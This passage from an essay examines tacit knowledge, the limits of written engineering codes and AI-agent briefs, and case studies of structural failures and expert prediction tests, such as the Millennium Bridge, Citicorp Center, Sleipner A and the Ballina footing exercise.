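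Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, thought that even the clear cases were less clear than Hart supposed. He imagined a group of patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is obviously a vehicle, but Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the ban on vehicles covered it without asking what the ban was for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, argues that the deeper disagreement was about how formal law should be. A legal system can choose to follow the wording even when the result is silly, for the sake of predictability.

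An engineering rule can have the same problem when its wording covers a case that its basis does not. After the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, a reporter for *Engineering News* observed that its designers had applied the rules for ordinary columns to enormous ones that nobody had tested. Since these were still columns, the wording of a rule about columns would not have shown the designers that it might not apply.

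### Tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the name tacit knowledge to what people know without being able to put it fully into words. His summary, from 1966, was that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is the cyclist, who keeps upright by steering toward the side on which the bicycle is falling. The radius *r* of the curve has to be proportional to the square of the speed *v* divided by the angle of lean *a*. For small angles, with *a* in radians and *g* the acceleration due to gravity:

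r = v² / (g × a)

A cyclist leaning 5 degrees at 5 metres per second has to follow a curve with a radius of about 29 metres, or about 117 metres at twice the speed. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and nobody learns to ride by memorizing it, but an engineer could use it to program a riderless bicycle. The example therefore shows that a written rule can help some followers and not others, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is impossible to write down.

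Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it is. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divides it into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken "for no deep reason". People keep secrets, or they don't realize what someone else needs to be told. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. He found that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone, and that everyone who did succeed had been in personal contact with someone who knew how. Collins now classifies much of what the builders were missing as relational rather than impossible to write down. Someone could have written it down, at least bit by bit, if they had known what to include. The breakdown behind the Oregon firm's 15-pound roof was also relational knowledge until the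 engineer explained it to Barner.

Somatic tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, depends on how human bodies and brains work. In engineering, a mechanic uses it to tighten a bolt by feel. The mechanic may be unable to describe the feeling, but an engineer can specify a torque and supply a wrench that measures it.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and changes with it. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. The legal standard of care is an example in engineering, because it depends on the ordinary practice of other engineers. The law can refer to this practice in a sentence, but whoever applies the law has to know the practice.

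According to Collins, people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". But he allows that someone may find a scientific explanation of social life tomorrow. The three kinds of knowledge usually occur together. The mechanic with the bolt, for example, may know by feel how tight it is, and from colleagues how tight is good enough.

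### What engineers see

Some of what engineers know is visual. In *How Engineers Lose Touch* (*Invention & Technology*), the historian of technology Eugene Ferguson argues that engineers used to gain this knowledge by drawing, visiting plants and handling materials. By the 1980s, American engineering schools had largely replaced such training with mathematical analysis, which he thinks left engineers less able to picture how a design might go wrong.

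One of his cases is a refrigerator compressor that General Electric introduced in 1986. The company ended its tests of the new design well before the assumed lifetime of a refrigerator. None of the compressors failed. The technician in charge of the tests, who had worked in the laboratory for 30 years, reported that "they didn't look right, either". Heat had discolored them, the bearing surfaces looked worn, and some parts had a black, oily crust. Managers disregarded the report, and the company later replaced more than a million compressors at a cost of about $450 million.

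The technician had seen something that the pass criterion did not cover. But the report listed three visible signs, which someone could have added to the test procedure. Much of this knowledge could therefore be written down once a person had noticed what mattered. It is harder to write a procedure for noticing the next sign in a machine that nobody has built before. Ferguson also blames the technician's low status for the managers' decision, which a better procedure might not have changed.

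Ferguson claims that nearly all engineering failures come from faulty judgment rather than faulty calculation. He supports this with a series of well-known failures, which cannot show how common either cause is. Newspapers would not have reported a case in which an experienced technician disliked the look of a machine that then ran perfectly for 20 years.

### Unwritten, too expensive to write, or impossible to write

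People who say that a code "cannot" contain engineering judgment may mean only that nobody has written the knowledge down. This is true of much relational knowledge. One senior engineer, for example, had learned how little force it takes to brace a beam from a demonstration with a yardstick. The remedy is to ask the right person and write down the answer.

People who say a written rule cannot contain everything needed to apply it may also mean that writing it all down would take too much work. Hart allows that if the world had a limited number of features and people knew every way those features could combine, lawmakers could provide for each case in advance. But even 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether a roof is next to a taller building and whether that building has a parapet, have 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. One clause can cover many of them, but the committee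 writing the rule has to know which ones are alike in the respects that matter.

The third meaning is that nobody could write the knowledge down, no matter how hard they tried. The regress supports this only for the whole body of knowledge needed to apply a rule, because the reader always needs an ability that is not in the text, however long it becomes. It does not prove that any particular piece of knowledge is impossible to write down. Ryle held that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to state the reasons why a skilled person tends to succeed, but that being given those reasons does not by itself give someone the skill.

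Collins goes further than the regress by claiming that people do not know how to make collective knowledge explicit. But his claim rests on the failure of attempts so far, so a new technique could overturn it.

Much of the practical difficulty in writing a task for an AI agent probably comes from the first two problems, where the missing knowledge could be written down but nobody has asked for it, or there are too many cases to cover. A writer who treats all the missing knowledge as mysterious is making an excuse for a poor brief.

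### Expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists tried to write expertise down by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. They built programs, called expert systems, that applied the rules to new cases. *4D-ARE* (Yu and Zhao, 2026), a paper on specifying AI agents for business, argues that the methods for building such systems assumed that people could make their knowledge fully explicit. But when experts are asked how they know what caused a problem, they often answer, "I just see the pattern."

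One of the most successful rule-based systems was XCON, also called R1, which configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers ordered processors, memory, drives and cables in many combinations, and XCON checked that each order was complete and worked out where every part went. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it with the help of Digital's specialists. Digital began using it in 1980, when it had roughly 750 rules. In 1984, when McDermott and Judith Bachant reviewed its first four years, it had about 3,300. They saw no reason to believe that it contained all the knowledge relevant to its task, and they expected its development never to end.

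XCON did useful work for years, so its history does not show that expertise cannot be written down. Digital kept adding products and wanted the system to configure more types of computer, so the growth of the rule base does not measure how much the specialists had left unsaid. It is better evidence of the work needed to maintain written rules, since each new product could require new descriptions and rules, which people had to keep supplying.

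Expert systems were also brittle: they could fail badly just outside the cases their rules covered. A technician who meets an unfamiliar circuit board can look at its connectors and make a sensible guess about where it goes. A program with rules only for known boards cannot do this, and it may not detect that the board is outside its scope. Its builders could add a rule for detecting unfamiliar cases, but they would have to specify what counts as unfamiliar, which leads to the same regress.

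### Learning from examples

The strongest reply to the regress is that people can pass on a skill without stating it. Ryle would have agreed, since he thought people acquire skills through exercises, criticism and examples. A language model also learns largely from examples. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts the text better, and do not give it a grammar to apply. The resulting program writes fluent English, although no linguist has ever written down all the rules of English.

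This is a problem for anyone who thinks that machines cannot acquire collective knowledge, because Collins himself uses the rules of a language as an example of it. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) acknowledges "startling improvements in language handling" and that such systems could potentially keep up with changing human knowledge through the internet. An AI agent may therefore be able to learn something that nobody can write down as rules. A model trained on enough engineering texts, drawings and corrected designs may well acquire some of the judgment that the codes leave out. Developers can also train models on experts' choices between designs, without asking for explanations.

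Examples also leave something out, because they don't show which of their details matter. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used, or how quickly he did it. Similarly, Wittgenstein's pupil gave the right answers up to 1000, and his misunderstanding showed only afterwards. A model trained on hundreds of a firm's past roofs could learn to use 15 pounds per square foot without learning that the figure depends on light roofing. More varied examples would make this less likely, but someone has to know which variations to include.

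The other limit is knowledge that was never recorded in text or data. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that experts form much of their early knowledge of a subject in conversation within closed groups, which language models cannot or do not currently access. Their main example is a small survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. Although a physics professor had written the paper and one respondent called it "professionally done", the respondents recognized it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had few scientific accomplishments, and the style seemed wrong.

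The survey is good evidence of how physicists decide what to ignore, but it did not test whether a language model would make the same decision. An agent with a search tool could check several of the physicists' reasons, including the author's record and the journal's pattern of citing itself. The feeling that the style is wrong would be harder to check, though a model trained on thousands of physics papers might have learned something similar. Collins and Thorne's general point, that a model cannot learn from a conversation nobody recorded, is better supported. The senior engineer's answer about snow at one, three and six storeys exists as text only because Barner was in the office and wrote it down.

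However, an agent can learn things that are in no document, for example by running a simulation of wind and snow. This helps when the missing knowledge is about physics and the simulation is sound, but it would not help an agent find out what a local building official will accept or why a client rejected the last design.

### Writing goals instead of procedures

If procedures can never cover every case, a code could perhaps rely on performance-based rules instead. Schmidt, the structural engineer who described the ten kinds of engineering knowledge, argues for this in a column for the construction magazine ENR. He contrasts the Greek terms *techne*, knowing how to achieve an outcome defined in advance, and *phronesis*, knowing how to act appropriately in a particular context. He thinks ever longer codes promote *techne* and crowd out *phronesis*. Engineers also follow the letter of the code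 for fear of liability.

Schmidt proposes that the binding part of a code should contain only basic objectives and principles. A commentary would list specific methods that are "deemed to comply", and engineers could use other methods when they judged those better. This would help with some of the omissions in the Oregon cases. For instance, an engineer with a good reason to depart from an old height limit could argue from the objective instead of asking for an exception.

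But someone still has to judge whether a design meets the objective. Hart discusses laws that require a "safe system" of work, and observes that the extremes are easy to recognize but most real cases fall in between. Lawmakers can have a specialist body write detailed rules for each industry, or they can let people use their own judgment and have a court correct them afterwards. The first option produces another set of rules, and under the second an engineer may learn what the standard required only after something has gone wrong.

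The fear of liability that Schmidt describes could also weaken his proposal. If most engineers used the commentary's methods because they were legally safest, those methods would become ordinary practice, and courts would compare everyone else's work with them. The column argues from principle and offers no evidence on how performance-based codes have worked in practice.

Hart's account suggests using a fixed rule where few circumstances would change the right answer, and a broad standard where many would. By that test, a fixed rule suits the minimum thickness of concrete over steel reinforcement better than it suits the behaviour of an unusual tower in an earthquake.

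The same applies to a brief for an AI agent. "The hospital must remain usable after a major earthquake" leaves the agent free to find a good design and is closer to what the client wants than a list of beam sizes. Someone still has to decide which earthquakes count as major and whether a hospital without working lifts is usable. If the client writes those decisions into the brief as numbers, the agent has a set of rules again. Otherwise, either the agent or whoever grades its design has to make those decisions.

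## Design failures in which following the rules was not enough

In the Oregon cases, somebody in the office noticed what a clause left out before construction began, but sometimes nobody does. The designers of the London Millennium Bridge, Citicorp Center in New York, the Ronan Point flats in London and the Sleipner A platform in Norway all believed that their calculations satisfied the rules. People often mention the Hyatt Regency walkways in Kansas City alongside these structures, but the connection that failed there was far weaker than the code required.

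### The London Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge is a shallow suspension footbridge over the Thames. On its opening day, 10 June 2000, up to 100,000 people crossed it, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. The deck began to swing from side to side, and people held on to the balustrades. *Vibration serviceability of footbridges under human-induced excitation* (Živanović, Pavić and Reynolds, 2005) reports sideways accelerations of 0.20 to 0.25 g and movements of up to 7 centimetres. The bridge closed two days after opening and reopened in February 2002.

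The designers of the London Millennium Bridge had to follow the latest codes, according to *Dynamic Results* (2002), an article from the American Institute of Steel Construction. Britain's bridge standard had a check for vertical bouncing, and the deck moved vertically as predicted. For sideways movement, Živanović and colleagues found only one guideline with a limit for footbridges, ISO 10137. It allowed a peak acceleration of about 3% of g at the frequencies people feel most, and the deck reached six to eight times that under the opening-day crowd. But designers can apply such a limit only if they can predict the movement, and no published method gave the sideways force of a crowd, according to *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup, two of the bridge's engineers.

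Arup then measured the force by walking crowds over the closed bridge. People on a swaying deck adjust their steps to keep their balance, and in doing so they push the deck further the way it is already going. The average push per person turned out to be proportional to the deck's sideways speed:

F = k × v

Here *k* is about 300 newton-seconds per metre. At a deck speed of 0.1 metres per second, each person pushes with about 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a three-kilogram bag.

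Damping, the friction that makes a vibration die away, is also proportional to speed, but it acts against the motion. Each walker therefore cancels a little of the bridge's damping. When enough people are walking to cancel all of it, the sway grows until they can no longer walk normally. For a span that sways in a simple arc, the critical number of walkers is:

N = 8π × c × f × M / k

In this formula, *c* is the damping as a fraction of the amount that would prevent oscillation, *f* is the frequency of the sway and *M* is the effective moving mass. A hypothetical footbridge with 0.5% damping, a frequency of 0.8 hertz and an effective mass of 150 tonnes would have a critical number of about 50 people. Forty people could cross it all day without noticing any sway, but 60 could set it swinging.

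The engineers considered stiffening the bridge, but they would have had to make it more than nine times as stiff to raise its lowest sideways frequency from 0.49 hertz to above 1.3. They instead added 37 hydraulic dampers, sized for two people per square metre.

Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, concluded that any bridge with a sideways frequency below about 1.3 hertz could behave the same way under a large enough crowd, so the bridge's unusual shape was not to blame. A 1975 film shows the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge of conventional design, swaying at 0.7 hertz under a crowd of demonstrators. A German report had described a swaying footbridge in 1972, and Japanese researchers published a study of another in 1993. A few people therefore knew about the effect, but Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith say that practising bridge engineers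 had not heard of it. In Collins's terms, this was relational knowledge, which a committee could have written into a code if the right people had talked to each other.

### Citicorp Center

The 59-storey Citicorp Center, completed in 1977, stands on four legs, one at the middle of each side, because a church occupied one corner of the site. V-shaped steel braces eight storeys high, called chevrons, carry the wind forces to the legs. *City Perils*, the 1995 New Yorker article by Joe Morgenstern that made the case public, reports that the city's code required engineers to calculate only the effect of wind blowing square against a face.

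In 1978 Diane Hartley, an engineering student at Princeton, studied the tower for her thesis. Her calculations indicated that wind striking a corner caused significantly higher stresses than wind on one face, according to AIA Trust's *LeMessurier Stands Tall* (2016). The tower's structural engineer, William LeMessurier, later did the calculation himself and found that corner winds raised the strain by 40% in four of the eight chevrons in each tier.

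That alone would not have worried LeMessurier much, but he had also learned that the builders had bolted the brace joints he had designed to be welded. Engineers Ireland's *Citicorp Center tower* reports that the steel supplier proposed the change and his New York office approved it. The bolts only had to resist the pull of the wind minus the weight of the building, which presses the joints together. For example, if the wind pulls with a force of 400 and the weight presses with 300, the bolts carry 100. If the pull grows by 40% to 560, the bolts carry 260, an increase of 160%. The encyclopedia article *Citicorp Center engineering crisis* reports the same increase.

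LeMessurier told Citicorp Tower's owners about the design error, and welders secretly strengthened the joints at night. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review of a book by Michael Greenburg, reports a one-in-16 chance of failure in powerful diagonal winds.

Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards institute, dispute this. Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019), in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, modelled a similar tower, using pressures that a Japanese laboratory had measured at hundreds of points on a wind tunnel model, 1,000 times a second. Wind on a face was worse in every respect that mattered:

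| Peak value in the NIST model | Wind on a face | Wind on a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Overturning moment at the base (giganewton-metres) | 6.58 | 4.35 |
| Force in the most heavily loaded leg (meganewtons) | 104 | 73.7 |
| Demand divided by capacity, most heavily loaded brace | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Dat Duthinh, one of the researchers, later obtained the measurements from the original 1970s wind tunnel tests. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh suggests that LeMessurier treated a corner wind as two steady face winds that peak together. Their effects cancel in some braces and add in others, where the force doubles if each wind is as strong as a full face wind. Duthinh thinks this combination was too rare to matter because real gusts do not peak on both faces at once.

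The 2016 edition of ASCE 7 has designers apply 75% of each face wind at the same time. In a brace where the two effects add fully, the total is 1.5 times the effect of one face wind. An engineer using this simple rule would therefore also find corner winds worse for such a brace, and would need detailed wind tunnel data to show otherwise.

Park and colleagues acknowledge limits to their 2019 study. They had no complete drawings, so they chose the sizes of the steel members themselves, and they left out the surrounding buildings and the sloping top. The study is good evidence about which wind direction is worse, but it can't show how strong the real bolted joints were. NIST's *Blown Away*, also by Duthinh, concludes that the repair was unnecessary whether the joints were bolted or welded, provided the building had been safely designed for face winds, but nobody has published a test of whether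 it was.

It is also unclear whether the design fully complied with the code. Park and colleagues say only that the 1970 code "can be interpreted" as allowing designers to consider face winds alone. The encyclopedia article adds that LeMessurier's firm used the safety factor for a truss where the one for a column applied. Penn State's *Citicorp Center* states that before 1968 the city required buildings to resist wind "from any direction", and that in the early 1970s engineers ordinarily considered corner winds when designing tall buildings. If so, other engineers were doing more than the code required, and LeMessurier's original design fell short of their practice.

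So, for such a famous case, Citicorp is fairly weak evidence of a dangerous gap in the rules. If NIST is right, the code's simple wind check was adequate for this tower and the engineer's later judgment was mistaken, though he erred on the side of caution.

### Ronan Point

Ronan Point was a 22-storey block of flats in East London, built from factory-made concrete panels. It had no separate frame, so the wall panels, joined with mortar, carried the floors and the walls above them.

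On 16 May 1968, gas exploded in a corner flat on the 18th floor. The blast blew out the outer wall panels that supported the corner of the building above. Those floors fell, and their weight brought down the corner below, almost to the ground. Four people died. The official inquiry estimated that the wall could resist about 21 kilopascals, roughly a fifth of atmospheric pressure. The explosion was not especially violent, and most of the flats that fell were far from the blast.

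British rules required the building to carry its own weight, its contents and the wind, but they did not require the designers to check on paper whether the other panels would stay up if one were removed. That omission had mattered less in buildings with a steel or concrete frame, because the beams and columns could usually carry the load around a gap. The rules depended on this ability, which nobody had written down as a requirement and which the panel system lacked.

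The inquiry found that the design met the building rules of the day. But when the local council had the block taken down in 1986, engineers found joints that the builders had only partly filled with mortar. Better joints might have limited the damage, but they would not have given the load another path.

In 1970 the government amended the Building Regulations so that an accident of this kind would not cause a disproportionate collapse. New York City adopted similar requirements the same year (Cohen, 2018, *Recurring Structural Failures*). The British rules required designers to consider an event that might never happen, either by showing that the building would survive the loss of a part or by making that part strong enough to resist a pressure of 34 kilopascals.

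### Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform intended for 82 metres of water in the North Sea. Its concrete base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells, four of which continued upward as shafts to carry the deck. On 23 August 1991 its builders were lowering the base in a fjord near Stavanger to test it when a wall cracked. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and broke up on the seabed. Everyone aboard escaped. The loss was about 700 million dollars.

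The wall separated a cell from one of the small triangular spaces where three cells met. Seawater filled that space and pressed on the wall. The designers had calculated the forces with a finite element program, which divides a structure into small blocks and works out the force in each. The blocks around the triangular spaces were too large and badly proportioned, so the program underestimated the shear by about 47%. The designers made the wall too thin for the real load, and some of the steel bars at its ends were too short.

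If a calculated value is 47% too low, the real value is almost 1.9 times as large. For the concrete beam described earlier, a calculated demand of 140 kN would correspond to a real demand of 264 kN. The beam would pass its check at a ratio of 0.93, although the real demand exceeded even its nominal strength of 200 kN.

The platform's wall therefore passed the strength check on paper. It would have failed with the correct shear, so the case does not show that the strength rule was wrong. A strength clause takes the demand as given, and the designers had no reason to doubt the shear value the program supplied.

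A rough hand calculation could have given them one. At a depth of 65 metres, seawater exerts a pressure of about 650 kilopascals. If a wall spans 4 metres between its supports, a strip of it one metre high carries about 2,600 kN, or about 1,300 kN at each support. The real wall was more complicated, but an engineer who saw a figure of around half the expected value would want an explanation. After the accident, a more careful computer analysis predicted that the wall would fail under 62 metres of water, and it had actually failed at about 65.

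Engineers already had a warning about trusting such programs. In 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow, a few hours after several thousand people had watched a basketball game there. Few engineers would have attempted the roof's complicated frame of steel rods without a computer. In the *Invention & Technology* article, Ferguson cites the engineer Henry Petroski's comment that answers to six significant figures can give engineers "an unwarranted confidence". Users of a commercial program can't easily find all its assumptions, and have to accept the results on faith or check them independently.

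Ferguson also describes a 1960s proposal by the British engineer Alfred Pugsley, who later served on the Ronan Point inquiry. Pugsley wanted the chief engineer of any pioneering project to have a "sparring partner", a senior engineer with access to the same information and enough standing that the chief could not ignore their advice. Such a person might well have asked for the hand calculation.

Jiang and colleagues found that a physics simulation was much better than a language model for grading an agent's designs. But Sleipner shows that a simulation can be wrong too, and a grader that relies on the same faulty model as the designer will not detect the error.

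### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed during a dance, killing 114 people. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, both hung from the same long steel rods, which ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one. The steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the ceiling to the upper walkway and the other from the upper walkway to the lower one.

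With continuous rods, the connection under the upper walkway's beam carried only that walkway. After the change, the lower walkway hung from the upper one's beam, so the same connection had to carry both, which doubled its load. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the upper one's legs, the upper person's grip has to hold them both.

The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) found that the connection had about 31% of the strength the Kansas City code required. Even the original version would have had only about 60%. Although the engineers' seal was on the drawings, nobody had calculated the strength of the revised connection. According to the ENR review, the changed drawing never got the thorough check it needed. Missouri later revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible.

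The rules contained what was needed to prevent this collapse, so the case supports enforcement and independent review rather than the claim that codes leave things out. An automatic check of the connection against the code would have rejected it. The same kind of check would have passed the Millennium Bridge and Ronan Point, because the rules did not include the load that mattered in each case. It would also have passed Sleipner's wall if it had used the designers' shear figure.

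### What these cases can prove

People remember these structures because something went wrong with them. One sound example is enough to show that a design can meet the written rules and still be unsafe or unusable, but these examples can't show how often that happens. To find out, someone would have to count how many of the designs that met a code in a given year later failed, and how many of those failures a better rule would have prevented. Almost all of the designs would probably be standing without trouble, which is a point in favour of the codes.

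But a structure can stand for years without being tested. The Auckland bridge had carried traffic for years before a large crowd walked across it. The swaying starts only above a critical number of people, so Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith warn that a bridge's good behaviour under smaller crowds does not predict how it will behave above that number. Similarly, Ronan Point would have seemed sound if no gas had leaked. Counting collapses therefore underestimates how many compliant designs have a hidden weakness.

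Hindsight also makes the missing rule look obvious. In the late 1990s, the bridge's designers had no particular reason to investigate the sideways force of footsteps over the many other effects they could have studied, and an engineer who investigated every possible effect would never finish a design. During the repair, Arup added dampers to stop a crowd from synchronizing with vertical movement. Its own tests had found no sign of this, but other researchers believed it could happen. Arup had to judge how much to spend on a doubtful risk, and if the vertical movement never appears, nobody will be able to tell whether the dampers prevented it or the money was wasted.

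The evidence for a missing rule is strongest for the Millennium Bridge, where engineers measured the force and found that it explained the swaying. It is nearly as strong for Ronan Point. At Sleipner the missing element was a check on the analysis, and the Citicorp case remains disputed. None of the cases shows that judgment would have worked better, since experienced engineers were in charge of all four designs.

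### How codes change after a failure

Codes do change in response to failures. British and New York regulations both changed within about two years of the Ronan Point collapse. The lesson of the Auckland bridge spread much more slowly, perhaps because nobody was hurt and few engineers heard of it. The repair of Citicorp Center stayed secret for 17 years, so code committees could not learn from it. Engineers Ireland finds it curious that LeMessurier did not try to change the New York code if he thought it was dangerously wrong about corner winds.

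Rules written after an accident tend to focus on the details of that accident. Cohen points out that the 1970 rules in Britain and New York repeatedly referred to "walls" and "wall panels", probably because the building that collapsed was made of panels. Neither set of rules explicitly required designers to consider the structure as a three-dimensional whole, which would have been the more general lesson.

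The Millennium Bridge led to a series of rules. A British highways standard of 2001 set 1.5 hertz as the upper frequency for sideways swaying. In *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, Low and Burnton of Arup say they know of no basis for that figure. They think 1.3 hertz is reasonable, since the fastest marching unit in the British Army takes 140 paces a minute, which pushes a deck sideways at 1.17 hertz. The current British rule for highway footbridges, Standards for Highways' *CD 353* (2020), requires designers to calculate sideways and twisting accelerations for all frequencies below 2.5 hertz.

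New Steel Construction's *AD 428* (2019), an advisory note for designers, describes footbridges whose decks sway and twist at the same time. The rules had developed a new gap in how they covered this movement. Read literally, the European standard required designers to check it but left the acceleration limit to each country, and the British annex referred them to a clause that contained no such limit. Owners of some recently built footbridges had to add dampers or stiffening.

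The explanation behind the rules has changed as well. Arup's engineers thought that the crowd had fallen into step with the bridge. Czaplewski and Bocian (2025), in *Structural lateral dynamic stability requirements due to pedestrian loading*, report that later research has found this is neither the main cause of the sway nor necessary for it, because people who keep their own pace can also feed energy into the sway as they adjust their balance. They consider the British guidelines arguably the most advanced available, but the guidelines were adjusted to match measurements from the Millennium Bridge alone, so nobody knows how well they fit other bridges. Czaplewski and Bocian also expect the next European standard to rely on provisions from research that ended more than 15 years ago, and to include them only as an optional annex.

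Even with a correct formula for the critical number of walkers, someone has to choose how many people the bridge should carry. Arup used two people per square metre for the Millennium Bridge repair. For a cycle bridge in Amsterdam, the engineers and the client agreed on 0.5, because few pedestrians would use it and designing for a higher density would have been disproportionately expensive. A protest march could exceed that density.

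Engineers sometimes miss a warning that is already in a standard. Cohen describes high-strength steel rods that broke soon after installation in a marine structure in the early 2000s. The rods had a zinc coating, and the coating process can make very strong steel brittle. A standard on coated steel had included a warning about this since 1974. The separate standard for the rods appeared a year later, and the engineers who chose the rods did not know of the warning. An AI agent that can search every standard might do better, provided its search includes documents about coatings.

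### Does compliance show reasonable care?

An engineer whose design fails may say in court that it met the code. According to *The duty of care in design*, an i-law chapter for construction lawyers, design contracts normally set much the same standard of care as the Alabama rules. Most designers regard the current standards as the state of the art they are expected to apply. The chapter discusses whether applying them is enough or whether a designer must also anticipate how they may develop, and it covers a judgment on this question that many designers may find surprising.

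Under American law, compliance with a statute or regulation is evidence of care, but a court can still find negligence if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. This usually depends on what the designer knew or should have known. Under that test, the designers of the Millennium Bridge would have a good defence, because hardly anyone in their field knew about the swaying. LeMessurier's defence would have been weaker if his tower had fallen, assuming Penn State is right about ordinary practice at the time.

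A contractor can follow a standard carefully and still be liable if its design falls short of what it promised in the contract. The foundations of the Robin Rigg offshore wind farm, in the Solway Firth between Scotland and England, followed an international standard in which one value in an equation was wrong by a factor of about ten. The equation therefore greatly overestimated the strength of the grouted joints that held the turbines up, and the joints began to slip. The trial judge found that the contractor, MT Højgaard, had not been negligent in relying on the standard. But in 2017 the UK Supreme Court held the company liable for repairs costing about 26 million euros, because it had promised in the contract that the foundations would be designed to last 20 years.

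Courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish what due care required. Cohen observes that these experts often check a failed structure against the same codes its designers used, and judge the designers by what the experts themselves happen to know. This can excuse an error that the whole profession shares. Pugsley thought it more dangerous for an entire profession to adopt a faulty doctrine than for a chief engineer to go unchecked. He cited the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge, which collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940. He thought the profession had become too inward-looking and had missed relevant knowledge in neighbouring fields.

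The law has a partial remedy for this. In an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tugs carried working radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible anyway, because an entire trade may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The equivalent precaution for a bridge engineer in the 1990s would have been to find a German report from 1972 and recognize that it applied to the design. A court would probably hesitate to call that obvious. It may hesitate less as searching the literature becomes quicker, since it is harder to justify skipping a precaution that takes only a few minutes.

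## How reliable engineers' judgment is

The engineers Gainsburg studied treated their judgment as the final authority over a design, but watching them work doesn't show whether that judgment is right. Testing it means asking engineers to predict a number and then measuring the real value. Geotechnical engineers, who deal with soil and foundations, have done this several times, perhaps because it is much cheaper to load a bank of earth until it fails than to do the same to a tower.

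### An embankment loaded until it failed

In 1974 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added soil to an embankment north of Boston until it collapsed. Seven acknowledged experts had predicted how much more soil it would take, and each had given a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. Hynes and Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and Christian (2007) summarizes them in *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise*.

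The embankment failed after 18.7 feet (5.7 metres) of new fill. The experts' average estimate was 15.6 feet, about 17% too low. Christian considers this a good estimate, especially since collapse depends on the embankment's total height and the new fill was only the last part of that height. The error was also on the cautious side.

The ranges were much worse. None of the seven contained the true value, although three or four should have if the experts had judged their own uncertainty correctly. If their errors were independent, seven correctly judged ranges would all miss only once in 128 times. The errors probably weren't independent, because all seven experts were judging the same ground, and one surprise in it could have misled them all. Each expert also gave a minimum and a maximum, and only three of those wider ranges contained the true value.

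Twenty-six people in the audience made estimates too, and 16 of their 50% ranges contained the true value. Christian does not know why they did better than the experts. They had much less time to study the problem, so they may have admitted to more doubt.

This kind of overconfidence can make a design less safe even when the best estimate is good, because an engineer who feels sure of a soil's strength sees less reason to add margin or order another test. Gregory Baecher, a geotechnical engineer, thinks people can learn to judge their own uncertainty, though it takes time. In slides printed in Texas A&M University's *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture Booklet* (2021), he also advises never asking experts for the probability of a rare event, and the collapse of a building designed to code is one.

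### Fifty predictions for one footing

A more recent test had a worse result. *Insights from a shallow foundation load-settlement prediction exercise* (Doherty, Gourvenec and Gaone, 2017) describes two almost identical concrete footings, 1.8 metres square, on soft clay at Ballina in Australia. The researchers published extensive soil data and invited anyone to predict the load at which a footing would fail. They received 50 entries from 88 engineers in 13 countries, and 11 of the entries came from undergraduates. The researchers then stacked concrete blocks on the footings until the footings failed, at 205 kN.

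The predictions ranged from 130 to 2,240 kN, with an average of 404 kN. Only about 10% were within 20% of the measured value, and 82% were too high, which is the dangerous direction. Predictions of how far the footing would sink under half its failure load ranged from 0.1 millimetres to more than 1.2 metres, while the true figure was 6 millimetres.

The most accurate entry used a formula that fits on one line:

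capacity = A × N × s

Here *A* is the area of the footing, *N* is a standard factor of about 6, and *s* is the shear strength of the clay. With a strength of 10 kilopascals, the answer is 3.24 × 6 × 10, or 194 kN, which the entrant rounded to 200. The least accurate entry used essentially the same formula. The hard part was choosing the strength, since different types of soil test gave values from 8 to 14 kilopascals at the depth of the footing. That range alone gives answers from 156 to 272 kN. Some entrants also overlooked a gap between the footing and the wall of its pit, a mistake that could raise the calculated capacity by up to about 50%.

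Doherty and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and calculation method, and no strong link between accuracy and whether the entrant was a practitioner, an academic or a student. After the test, they concluded that the data were good enough and that the engineers' assumptions caused the errors, but by then it was easier to see which data to trust. The entrants were also volunteers who would not be liable for a mistake, so engineers on a paid job may well do better.

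A safety factor would have covered most of the errors. Foundations typically carry 25 to 50% of their capacity, a factor of two to four. If each of the 50 entrants had used a factor of two, loading the footing to half their predicted capacity, 17 would have broken it. With a factor of three, only 3 would have.

### When intuition deserves trust

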